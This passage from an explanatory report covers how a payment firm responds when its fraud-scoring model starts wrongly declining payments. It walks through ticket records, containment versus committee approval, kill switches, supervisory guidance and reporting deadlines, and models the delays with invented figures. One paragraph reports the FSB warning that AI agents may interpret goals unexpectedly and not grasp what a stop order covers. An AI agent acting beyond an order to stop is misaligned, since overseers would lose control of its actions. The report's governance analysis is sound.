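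A good ticket also records separately when someone orders containment and when the order takes effect. Huynh and colleagues separated approval from execution in their system because an approved step can still fail for technical reasons. In the invented example, three people have done useful work in the 45 minutes since the alert, but time-to-action is still running.

O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document*, a template from Google's book on reliability, has similar fields: a summary, the current commander, a detailed status and the conditions for ending the incident. Responders using it should update the summary at least every four hours. At the invented firm, payments could fail for another 86,400 customers between updates, so software should refresh the harm figure every few minutes.

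### Three records of one event

The operations team owns the ticket, and other teams open their own records. The model risk team writes a model risk finding, a formal note of a weakness that the model owner must fix. Compliance staff open a case if customers complain or if the firm may have broken a rule. Firms often keep these records in separate tools.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar layers of human oversight. Some people correct individual outputs in real time, others study the system's behaviour over many decisions and redesign or retrain it, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. The framework is about people and tasks, so applying it to software tools is an interpretation. It helps explain why one record rarely serves everyone, since an engineer needs the error logs from the past ten minutes and a compliance officer needs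 the names of the customers.

Suppose nobody links the three records. An engineer repairs the data field on Friday night, sees the decline rate return to 2%, switches the model back on and closes the ticket. She doesn't know that the model risk team has restricted the model, because the restriction is recorded in another tool. The compliance case lists only the customers who complained, perhaps 300, and a committee that reads it will think the incident was small. If the same field caused two minor incidents in the spring, those tickets are closed too, and the validator who reviews the model in the autumn may never see the pattern.

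Most of this is easy to prevent. The firm can put the same incident number on all three records, use one timeline and one harm estimate, and keep the main ticket open while any linked record is open. Merging the three records would go too far, because a compliance case may contain personal details or suspicions about named customers. Nelson and colleagues recommend restricting incident records to authorised staff.

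### Investigation and escalation

During the investigation, Google allows only the operations team to change the system. Its chapter illustrates why with a fictional outage in which an engineer applies a fix without telling the colleague in charge, and the remaining servers restart with his change and fail. A payment firm could easily make the same mistake. If one person raised the decline threshold while another switched models, nobody could tell which step had worked.

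The commander keeps a shared document up to date so that newcomers can catch up without interrupting the engineers. Google also requires an explicit handover, which matters on a Friday evening. The outgoing commander tells her replacement that he is now in command and stays on the call until he confirms it.

Preserving evidence can delay containment. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Google puts stopping the damage ahead of restoring the service and preserving evidence. If copying first took ten minutes, the invented firm would wrongly decline another 3,600 payments. The choice is easier with a fraud model than with a hacked server, because sending payments to fixed rules need not erase the model, its inputs or its logs. The team can usually contain the fault first and copy the evidence afterwards, provided the firm was already storing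 each payment's inputs and the model version that scored it.

People usually call a team's request for help "escalation". Nelson and colleagues use that term only for adding people or time, and use "elevation" for bringing in more senior managers. Engineers who can't find the fault need escalation, for example to a colleague who knows the data feed. If they have found a workable fallback but nobody present has the authority to order it, they need elevation to a manager, because more engineers couldn't authorize it either.

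### Stopping the harm and judging the model

The emergency decision to contain an incident depends on whether customers and the firm will suffer less over the next few hours if the model stops making payment decisions. The person deciding needs to know the harm per minute and roughly how well the fallback works. She doesn't need to know the cause, and if she turns out to be wrong, she can send payments back to the model.

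The governance decision covers what caused the incident, how to fix it and whether to use the model again. It needs stronger evidence than containment does because it commits the firm for months. It also needs people who did not build the model, because the builders may be too ready to trust their own repair. A model risk committee should make this decision, at least for important models, but containment does not need a committee.

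Containment can also do damage, which is a serious reason for caution. A fallback may miss fraud that the model would have caught, and a firm may never recover the money from an instant transfer. Suppose the invented firm counts one missed fraud as nineteen wrong declines, as in the earlier threshold example. The fallback would prevent 360 wrong declines a minute, so it would be worth using unless it missed more than about 19 extra frauds a minute (360 ÷ 19), or one in every 630 or so payments. This assumes that the fallback refuses no more honest customers than the healthy model did. Fixed rules probably refuse more, which would lower the break-even number.

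This risk is a reason to involve someone senior. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leaders may have authority over high-impact steps such as shutting down critical services. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample list of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and consults legal staff. Leaders or an incident commander can make the decision by telephone, whereas a committee needs a paper, a meeting and enough members present.

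Leaving the model running is also a decision. At 18:40 it means accepting six wrong declines a second, and the ticket should record who accepted that and why. Otherwise there is no record of the choice to wait, while anyone who orders the fallback is held responsible for the result.

Containment can be hard to distinguish from a change to the model. Raising the decline threshold to a value the firm tested in advance is containment, but if an engineer picks a new threshold by guesswork on Friday night, the firm is running a model that nobody has reviewed. Japan AISI recommends isolating the smallest faulty part so that the rest can keep working, which here might mean ignoring the changed field. A fraud model without one of its inputs may behave in ways that nobody has tested, even though removing an input sounds gentler than switching the model off.

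Temporary measures also tend to stay in place. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last, such as an emergency workaround to be removed within hours or a temporary one to be removed within two weeks. If the invented firm still uses fixed rules a month later, it has adopted a new way of deciding payments without approval. An expiry date on the ticket would force somebody to ask the committee whether to keep the rules.

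### From the committee paper to closure

The incident frameworks cover this stage in the least detail. NIST's examples of roles include leaders, lawyers and system owners, and the Coalition for Secure AI's sample list has an incident commander, engineers, legal staff and communications staff. Neither list includes an independent validator or a model risk committee, though the Coalition does ask for leadership approval at key stages of recovery.

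The committee paper must give members the information they need to choose between the options open to them. This includes the cause of the fault, how certain the investigators are about it, the estimated harm, including to customers who never complained, and the fraud that the fallback may have missed. The model owner should not edit the validator's opinion before members see it. In the invented example, the paper should also explain why the firm accepted a changed input without checking it, since repairing one field does not prevent the same problem in another.

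The committee may then approve the model's return, require changes, limit it to certain payments, retire it or send the paper back for more evidence. If the repair changed only the data feed, a firm's policy might let the model owner and the validator approve the return and report it to the committee afterwards. A retrained model is a new version, so the committee has more reason to review it.

In the payments industry, Ozkan's *Payments Leaders Need AI Controls They Can Explain in 24 Hours* argues that firms spend too little time settling who owns a decision, what evidence they must log and how a change gets approved. He wants firms to be able to replay old cases, compare the outcomes and return safely to an earlier version. Ozkan runs Flagright, which sells compliance software, so he has a commercial interest in the advice. He offers principles, but no severity scale, division of roles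 or response times that another firm could copy.

Replay is a good test for the invented firm. Engineers can run the 720,000 payments from the first hour of the fault through the repaired system, which should decline about 14,400 of them, compared with the 36,000 the faulty system declined. They can then send 5% of live payments, or 600 a minute, to the model and leave the rest with the fallback. In five minutes, a working model would decline about 60 of those 3,000 payments and a faulty one about 150, a difference far too large to be chance. If the model were still faulty, it would wrongly decline about 90 payments during the test.

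A normal decline rate justifies sending the model more traffic but not closing the ticket. Nelson and colleagues recommend declaring recovery complete once set criteria are met, and writing a report on the incident, the response and the lessons. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests holding the review within one or two weeks of resolution and focusing on the system's weaknesses rather than on blame. Google has its teams agree on completion targets for the resulting repairs, which engineers must then balance against other work.

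Closure should also depend on what the firm has done for its customers. It may need to contact people whose payments failed, lift any blocks that the model placed on their accounts and tell the affected shops. Because of label delay, the invented firm may not know for months how much fraud the fixed rules missed that Friday evening, so the ticket needs a date for a follow-up check.

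## Which rules and deadlines apply during an incident?

Supervisors' guidance on models covers who may approve a model, how independent staff check it and what must happen when it changes. Separate laws require firms to report serious incidents, sometimes within hours, so a report can be due while engineers are still looking for the cause.

### India's guidance on models

In its June 2026 draft, the Reserve Bank of India asks each firm to rank its models by risk, based on how much a model matters to the business and its customers, how complex it is and, for AI, how far the firm relies on its output without human involvement. The board's risk committee approves high-risk models, and the firm may delegate approval of the rest. Each firm also defines in advance what counts as a material change. A model that changes materially must go through validation and approval again, and even a minor change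 needs a documented impact assessment first.

Besides fallbacks and kill switches, the draft calls for timely action, such as restricting the model, if a model's risk exceeds what the firm has agreed to accept. The firm should also report that action to the board committee, but the draft doesn't call for getting the committee's permission first.

The central bank issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. It is looser than the draft, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. Firms still need kill switches, but the central bank declined to set uniform standards for them. It also set no compliance deadline. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may deploy a model before validating it, with suitable controls and approvals.

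Press reports differ on who now approves high-risk models. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) says a committee of senior managers approves them. *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the board's risk committee does, as in the draft. Kumari's account is more likely to be right, because EconoTimes also describes a board-approved "framework", and Mint says the final version replaced this with a board-approved policy. If Kumari is right, approval may become quicker, since managers can usually meet at shorter notice than board members.

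Some critics wanted firmer rules. Dhruv Garg, a lawyer quoted in ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026), argued that the draft left too much to individual firms and called for common tests of drift. The case for flexibility is that a small co-operative bank and a national payments bank can't sensibly use the same procedures. But without a common standard, two firms could both claim to have a kill switch even if one firm's switch works in seconds and the other's needs a software release.

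### The United States and the United Kingdom

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. In it, the agencies asked banks to validate models independently, monitor them and compare their results with actual outcomes. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that this approach assumes a validated model will behave consistently until its next review, which may not be true of a model that the firm keeps retraining.

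On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. According to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, it excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. My Daily Executive's *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), a post on a personal blog, adds that the guidance excludes processes that follow fixed rules and applies most directly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

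The guidance excludes generative and agentic systems, so it still covers an ordinary fraud model that scores payments but not a software agent that reviews and releases held payments. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, criticizes the agencies for removing the old expectations for such systems without saying what replaces them. It predicts that examiners will keep asking questions anyway.

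In November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current US government term for what earlier laws call artificial intelligence. Under the framework, examiners should judge a system by its autonomy, the degree of human oversight and the possible consequences of its failure. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may therefore carry more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to get closer attention.

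The framework also covers systems that do harm while running normally in technical terms, as the invented firm's model does when it returns wrong answers on time. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) lists the suggested safeguards, which include limits on how fast an agent can act, fallback procedures and ways to suspend the agent. A person assigned to oversee a system needs both the knowledge to judge it and the authority to halt it. The framework creates no enforceable standards, as Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains, though examiners may refer to it when they assess a bank.

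The UK's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published in 2023 and put into effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, and covers all their important models, including fraud models. Its five principles deal with identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk, including restricting a model's use and escalating problems to senior staff.

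SR 26-2 and SS1/23 are addressed to banks, and the firms named in the Indian guidance include payments banks but not payment processors as such. The invented firm is a processor, so much of this guidance would affect it through its bank customers. Under the final Indian guidance, a bank is accountable for a model's results even if an outside firm supplies the model. A bank that relies on the invented firm's fraud model therefore has good reason to include in the contract the right to monitor and suspend the model.

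### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

US supervisors were already asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems before the OCC published its framework. A Reuters report of 13 October, published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), says that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC also asked what limits banks set on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions and whether banks can trace their decisions. The questions focused on areas such as cybersecurity, so they do not show that supervisors had tested the off switch on any bank's fraud model. The report's unnamed sources said the agencies were still gathering information and had not yet told banks what to do. The three agencies declined to comment. Euro-zone supervisors were asking banks to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them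 in a controlled way.

Two days later the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the final version of its sound practices for AI. Four of the twelve practices concern firm-wide governance and eight cover managing AI from first use to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Topics in the June consultation version included performance management and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

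The FSB also dropped earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now warns that AI agents do not reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. This matters for incident planning because a manager can't rely on an agent to understand what an order to stop covers, as an employee would, so the agent needs technical limits on what it can reach. The FSB can't impose a deadline on any bank, however. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026, consultation version) states in its front matter that the FSB's activities are not binding.

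### The reporting clocks

Legally binding deadlines come from laws on operational incidents, customer accounts and financial crime. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and payment firms since January 2025.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notification | The firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident |
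| DORA, intermediate report | The firm submits the first notification | 72 hours |
| DORA, final report | The firm submits its latest intermediate report | 1 month |
| US incident notification, banks | The bank determines that a serious computer-security incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| US incident notification, service providers to banks | The provider determines that an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, its service for at least 4 hours | As soon as possible, to the affected banks |
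| UK, existing duty to notify the Financial Conduct Authority | The firm becomes aware of a problem that could seriously harm customers | Immediately |
| UK operational incident rules for banks, due in March 2027 | The bank decides that the incident meets a reporting threshold | 24 hours for the first report |
| US Regulation E, errors in consumers' electronic transfers | The bank receives a customer's notice of an error | 10 business days to investigate; usually up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account |
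| US suspicious activity report | The bank first detects facts that may justify a report | 30 days, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect |

None of these deadlines runs from the start of the fault. The first DORA deadline and the US 36-hour deadline depend on when the firm judges an incident to be serious, so slow triage also delays the report. DORA limits this delay with its 24-hour backstop. If an incident becomes major only after that, the firm has four hours from the new classification.

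Suppose the invented firm is an EU payment institution and became aware of the incident when the engineer acknowledged the alert at 18:02 on Friday. If it classifies the incident as major at 20:30, the first notification is due four hours later, at 00:30 on Saturday. The 24-hour backstop, counted from when the firm became aware, falls at 18:02 on Saturday. The ticket should therefore record when the firm became aware of the incident and when it classified the incident for the regulator, which may differ from when it set its internal severity level.

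### Does a faulty fraud model count as a reportable incident?

DORA covers unplanned events that harm payment services, whether or not a computer fault or an attacker caused them. An incident without malicious access is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds. These include affecting 10% of the firm's average daily number of transactions, 100,000 clients, or at least two member states.

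At constant traffic, the invented firm processes 17.28 million payments a day, so the transaction threshold is 1.728 million. If only wrong declines count as affected, the firm would reach the threshold after 80 hours. If every payment that the faulty model scored counts, the firm would reach it after 2 hours and 24 minutes, at 20:04 on Friday. The number of affected clients also depends on a definition, because a processor may regard the shops as its clients rather than the people paying. A firm that settles these definitions in advance can classify an incident faster.

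The US rule is narrower. It covers harm to an information system, or to the information in it, that seriously disrupts a bank's services or is reasonably likely to do so. A failed software upgrade can qualify even if nobody attacked the bank. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that produces wrong decisions without delay. A bank could argue that declining 5% of payments instead of 2% is not serious enough. An email or a telephone call is sufficient to report an incident.

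These deadlines don't limit how long the harm may continue. If a bank with the invented firm's traffic used the full 36 hours to report and left the fault running, it would wrongly decline another 777,600 payments and still meet the deadline.

Regulation E and suspicious activity reports usually matter later, and mainly when a model has missed fraud. Regulation E's list of errors includes unauthorised and incorrect transfers, but not refused payments, because no transfer took place. If the model approved fraudulent transfers, each customer's notice would start a separate deadline, perhaps weeks after the fault.

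Fraud that gets through because of a software fault may be suspicious activity, though the fault itself is not. US law forbids a bank from telling the people involved that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so the bank should keep any mention of one out of widely shared incident tickets.

### Fraud detection and credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. At an online checkout, a model that decides whether a shopper may pay in instalments could therefore be high-risk, while one that decides whether her card has been stolen would not be. The classification depends on the system's purpose, even if both models use the same data and can refuse the same purchase.

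The high-risk duties include keeping records, having people oversee the system and giving them a way to interrupt it. A firm using a high-risk system must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if the firm has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For credit scoring, these duties apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it.

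There is a reasonable argument for exempting fraud models from the AI Act's high-risk duties, since payment firms already have legal duties to detect fraud and extra requirements could slow their response to new attacks. But a customer whose payment is wrongly refused may not care whether a credit model or a fraud model refused it. The exception removes only those high-risk duties, and data protection law and payment law still apply to fraud models.

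### Do the rules slow containment?

The invented firm's engineers want to move payments from the model to fixed rules. Under the Indian draft, firms should have such a fallback ready. The final version also excludes fixed-rule systems from its definition of a model, and so does SR 26-2, according to My Daily Executive. Fixed rules therefore need no model validation, though a firm in India must still manage their risks if they matter to its business. EU law limits the choice of fallback because payment firms must have transaction monitoring that can detect fraud. Switching the model off and approving everything would break that requirement.

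The Indian draft requires an impact assessment for any change to a model, which may delay more precise containment steps, such as ignoring the faulty field or raising the decline threshold. An engineer could therefore be allowed to switch the model off at 18:40 but have to write an assessment before making a smaller change that might protect customers better. The firm can avoid this delay by assessing and approving a few such changes before an incident.

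The rules have a larger effect on the return to service. Retraining a model would probably count as a material change and restart validation and approval, while repairing a data feed probably wouldn't. Suppose, in another invented case, that validation takes two weeks and the next committee meeting is four weeks after that. If the fixed rules miss one extra fraud a minute, the firm would approve about 60,000 more fraudulent payments over those six weeks, worth about €3 million at €50 each. The Indian provision for deploying a model before validation could shorten the wait, but it would return a less thoroughly tested model to live payments.

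Reporting can slow containment if the same people have to do both. The four-hour DORA deadline may arrive while the incident commander is still choosing a fallback, so it helps to give the regulatory report to somebody else. Managers may also wait for a committee because they fear criticism, even if no rule requires them to, but we can't tell from the rules how often this happens. For some banks, the obstacle may be technical. Reuters' source on the euro zone said that supervisors had asked firms to map their AI systems and prepare to switch them off and restart them safely, and that significant gaps remained at some of them.

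## Why does the response take hours or days?

Seven things have to happen between the start of a fault and its containment. The monitoring program detects the fault, somebody acknowledges the alert, and somebody triages it. The firm then has to find the person responsible for the model, gather evidence, obtain authority for a containment step and carry the step out. If these stages follow one another and the harm builds up at a constant rate, then

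H = r × (t_detect + t_acknowledge + t_triage + t_owner + t_evidence + t_authority + t_change),

where H is the total harm, r is the rate of harm and each t is the length of one stage. In the invented example, r is 360 wrong declines a minute.

A minute of delay lengthens the response equally in any stage, so a firm usually gains most by shortening the longest one. Stages can also overlap. If an analyst gathers evidence while a colleague looks for the model owner, only the longer task adds to the response time.

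### The invented example, handled slowly

The team in the earlier example was fairly prompt, rating the incident at the highest severity 45 minutes after the fault began. Suppose the same fault hits a slower firm. The details are again invented.

The on-call engineer acknowledges the 17:55 alert at 18:10. At 19:00 she rates the incident as medium, because the servers are healthy and a 5% decline rate does not look alarming. She leaves the model owner a message, and he answers at 10:00 on Saturday. By 14:00 he and a fraud analyst have traced the problem to the changed data field and want to switch to fixed rules, but neither has the authority to order it. The model risk committee approves the switch at 11:00 on Monday, and the engineers complete it at 11:30.

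| Stage (invented example) | Ends | Length | Wrong declines | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Friday 17:55 | 15 min | 5,400 | 0.4% |
| Acknowledgement | Friday 18:10 | 15 min | 5,400 | 0.4% |
| Triage | Friday 19:00 | 50 min | 18,000 | 1.3% |
| Finding the owner | Saturday 10:00 | 15 h | 324,000 | 22.8% |
| Gathering evidence | Saturday 14:00 | 4 h | 86,400 | 6.1% |
| Obtaining authority | Monday 11:00 | 45 h | 972,000 | 68.4% |
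| Carrying out the change | Monday 11:30 | 30 min | 10,800 | 0.8% |
| Total | | 65 h 50 min | 1,422,000 | 100% |

The refused payments are worth about €71 million. After the alert, people worked on the fault for 5 hours and 20 minutes, and for another 60 hours and 15 minutes nobody was working on it. The CUSUM detector described earlier could have found the fault in about six seconds, but that would have prevented only about 5,400 of the 1.42 million wrong declines.

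The incorrect severity rating caused far more wrong declines than slow detection did. On the firm's scale, 21,600 wrong declines an hour is level 1, which requires a containment decision within 30 minutes. The incident was instead rated medium, level 3, which allows until the next working day, so the committee's decision on Monday morning met the deadline. Had the incident been rated correctly at 19:00, the firm would have decided by 19:30 and completed the switch by 20:00. It would then have wrongly declined 50,400 payments, less than 4% of the actual number.

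The total is probably too high for a real firm, since fewer people make payments at night and shops would start calling to complain on Saturday morning. The example shows how the delays add up but isn't evidence of how long real firms take.

### Slow answers to frequent false alarms

People who receive many useless alerts start to answer them slowly or ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Most research on it comes from computer security and hospitals. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the security research, defines fatigue as beginning when the rate of false positives, or the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, exceeds what the organisation can tolerate.

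A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose it checks a million events, ten of which are attacks. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, analysts receive about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of their alerts are real. The survey cites measurements from one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If each alert took five minutes to check, an analyst there would work more than 800 hours, on average, to reach one attack.

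Hospital figures are similarly discouraging. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, and others in which 86% to 99% of patient-monitor alerts were false. An override does not prove that an alert was wrong, because a doctor may have a good reason to go ahead with a prescription. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) summarises older clinical studies that link high alarm volumes to more overrides, slower responses and less trust in the monitors. This evidence is the most directly relevant to acknowledgement time, though nurses on a ward work in very different conditions from engineers on call at home.

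*AlertGuardian* (2026) traces much of the alert noise in large cloud systems to badly written rules. Some thresholds are so low that normal variation triggers them constantly. Engineers also write overlapping rules, which send several alerts about one fault. A payment firm can easily make both mistakes when it monitors decline rates for many groups of customers.

### The queue for triage

An alert may also wait because the person who triages alerts is busy with another one. The simplest model of this is a single-server queue, in which one analyst takes alerts in the order they arrive. The alerts arrive at random, and triage takes 30 minutes on average, with some cases much shorter and others much longer (an exponential distribution). If S is the average triage time and ρ is the load, meaning the share of the analyst's time that triage takes up, the average wait before triage begins is

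W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ).

| Load | Alerts per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 1.9 | 9.5 hours |

One more alert every three hours or so is enough to raise the load from 80% to 95%, yet it makes the wait nearly five times as long. Random arrivals come in clusters, and the analyst can't save free time from a quiet hour for a busy one. At 95% load, the analyst has very little free time to clear a backlog.

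False alarms make this worse. The customer-segment tests in the invented example produce about seven a day, which together take three and a half hours to triage. If a desk with one analyst on duty around the clock was 80% busy before the firm introduced the tests, it would become nearly 95% busy, and the average wait would rise from 2 hours to 8.7. A firm that adds sensitive tests to catch small faults may therefore respond more slowly to large ones.

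These waits are long-run averages, which a queue at 95% load takes weeks to reach. They would also be half as long if every triage took exactly 30 minutes. Most importantly, a sensible firm would handle urgent alerts first, such as a jump in the overall decline rate, rather than taking all alerts in order of arrival. This works only if the software or the engineer recognises the urgent alert before triage.

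### Finding the right people and the evidence

Large cloud providers have so many teams that it is hard to find the right one to handle an incident. *DeepTriage* (2020) describes software that has assigned incidents to teams at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2017. It reports that such a platform has tens of thousands of teams and notes that customers suffer while an incident passes from one team to another. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) cites a finding that sending an incident to the wrong team can make mitigation take up to ten times as long. The average delay is presumably much shorter.

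A payment processor has far fewer teams, so its staff are more likely to know whom to call but get no answer, as in the hypothetical Friday night example. The changed data field may also belong to an outside supplier with its own on-call arrangements.

The most detailed figures on AI services come from Microsoft's incident records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number in other cloud services. The study also classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand.

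| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to mitigate (Microsoft's undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents that people reported before a monitor did | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Mitigation took about 72% longer for the AI services. Microsoft doesn't disclose the length of the time unit, so we can't tell whether the average was an hour or a day. The figures also don't divide the time into stages, so we can't tell whether engineers spent it on diagnosis or on waiting for permission.

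AI incidents may have taken longer partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. They also took longer for every type of fix, so a different mix of fixes cannot explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the gap to difficult diagnosis, because one symptom can have several causes. A strange answer from a model may come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a software bug or a user's mistake.

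About 14.5% of the severe AI incidents involved a model that ran without errors but gave invalid output. These incidents most closely resemble the invented fault, and users often noticed them first. Engineers took longer to mitigate incidents reported by people than those reported by monitors, partly because monitors often attach diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide. Their alerts also identify the affected service, and about 9% of the AI incidents they raised had to be reassigned to another team, compared with 14% of those reported by people.

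Incidents with troubleshooting guides were also mitigated faster. *FixItFlow* (2026), another Microsoft study, examines this link using only incidents at the two highest severity levels, which go to on-call engineers immediately. This restriction matters because low-severity incidents can wait a long time before anyone works on them, which is why they took the longest to mitigate in the data from Chen and colleagues. Neither comparison proves that guides save time, since teams are more likely to write them for familiar problems, which are easier to fix anyway.

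Gathering evidence is slow because much of it is in written notes and in people's heads. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes finding the cause of a cloud incident as slow, error-prone work that requires expert knowledge and several kinds of unstructured data. *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024) describes a process at Microsoft in which engineers go back and forth several times to find the cause before mitigation begins.

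Engineers often don't wait for a full repair. Software bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents in Chen and colleagues' sample, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% by changing the code. They used rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier version or setting, in 15.2% of cases and improvised measures in 22.4%. In another 19.7%, the service recovered by itself. A payment firm shouldn't count on this, because a fraud model that has started to misread a data field will probably not recover without help.

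### Waiting for a committee

The invented firm lost most of its weekend waiting for authority. If a committee meets every T days and wants papers L days in advance, a problem that arises at a random moment waits on average

T / 2 + L.

For a weekly committee with papers due two days ahead, the average wait is 5.5 days, made up of 3.5 days until the next deadline and two days from the deadline to the meeting. The wait ranges from two days, if the paper is ready just before the deadline, to nine days, if it just misses it. In the invented example, a 5.5-day wait would mean about 2.85 million wrong declines.

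The Monday committee was quite flexible. If it had enforced a two-day rule for submitting papers, the deadline would have been 11:00 on Saturday, three hours before the model owner had his evidence. His paper would have gone to the following week's meeting, leading to 3.6 million more wrong declines.

Even when a committee has no other cases, a decision has to wait for its next meeting. Adding members would not shorten this wait the way adding analysts would shorten a triage queue. The firm would have to hold meetings more often, accept papers closer to the meeting or let somebody decide without the committee.

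### Does outside approval prevent failures?

A long wait might be worthwhile if the approval process caught enough bad changes. The best-known research on this comes from the DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme, now part of Google. DevOps is an approach to software in which the same teams build and run systems. The programme is unrelated to the EU law on operational incidents, which is also called DORA.

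DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) surveyed people who work in technology about how their organisations approve changes. Respondents whose organisations required an outside body or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers in software delivery. The survey found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that more approval steps lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and that these larger batches fail more often. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top-performing group.

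An analysis of the programme's earlier surveys, from 2014 to 2017, reached a similar conclusion. It found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and slower restoration of service after a failure, but had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* and Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* both quote the analysis. Octopus Deploy sells software for releasing changes, so it has an interest in this result.

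Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) say that the survey programme had collected data from over 31,000 professionals in six years. But the respondents were describing their own organisations, and the results are correlations. A company with old, fragile systems may adopt formal approval because its changes keep failing. Performance in these surveys also includes delivery speed, so a process that makes changes wait will lower an organisation's rating almost by definition. The lack of a link between formal approval and fewer failures is more informative, because slow approval doesn't directly affect the measure of failures.

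In *Implementing technology change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority analysed more than a million technology changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards, the committees that review major changes, approved over 90% of the ones they saw, and some boards rejected none all year. Even so, 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

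The boards may still have been useful. Major changes are more complicated and might have failed more often without a review. Engineers may also improve or withdraw a weak proposal because they know a board will read it. The FCA found some evidence for governance too. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had a lower share of changes that caused incidents. But the FCA measured only the age of the arrangements, and an experienced firm may do many other things well.

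Emergency changes are the type of change most like containment, because firms make them quickly and shorten some of the usual checks. Only 1.5% of the roughly 33,000 emergency changes in the FCA's sample caused a new incident, about the same rate as for changes in general. The FCA suggests that firms may be more careful with emergency changes, or that staff may not open a new incident record when one is already open, in which case the true rate could be higher.

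Suppose switching the invented firm to fixed rules on Friday evening carried a 1.5% risk of a new incident, and the committee's review would have removed this risk. Waiting from 19:30 on Friday until 11:00 on Monday causes about 1.37 million wrong declines. The wait would be justified only if the new incident were at least as bad as 91 million wrong declines (1.37 million ÷ 0.015), or more than five days of refusing every payment. The calculation leaves out the fraud that fixed rules might miss, which is a better reason for caution than the risk of a failed change.

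A model risk committee also has duties that a change board doesn't, such as deciding whether a model treats customers fairly. The research on software changes doesn't cover how well committees perform these duties. But it gives firms a reason to measure how long changes wait for outside approval, as DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends, because a firm that records only the total time to containment can't see how much of that time was spent waiting.

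### What a survey of US bankers shows about kill switches

The most widely quoted figures on whether banks are ready to stop a faulty model come from the *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks. The company surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 and asked in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared". Of these, 87 (37.83%) chose regulatory reporting of AI failures, 79 (34.35%) chose kill-switch protocols, and the other 64 chose customer remediation or preparedness for attacks.

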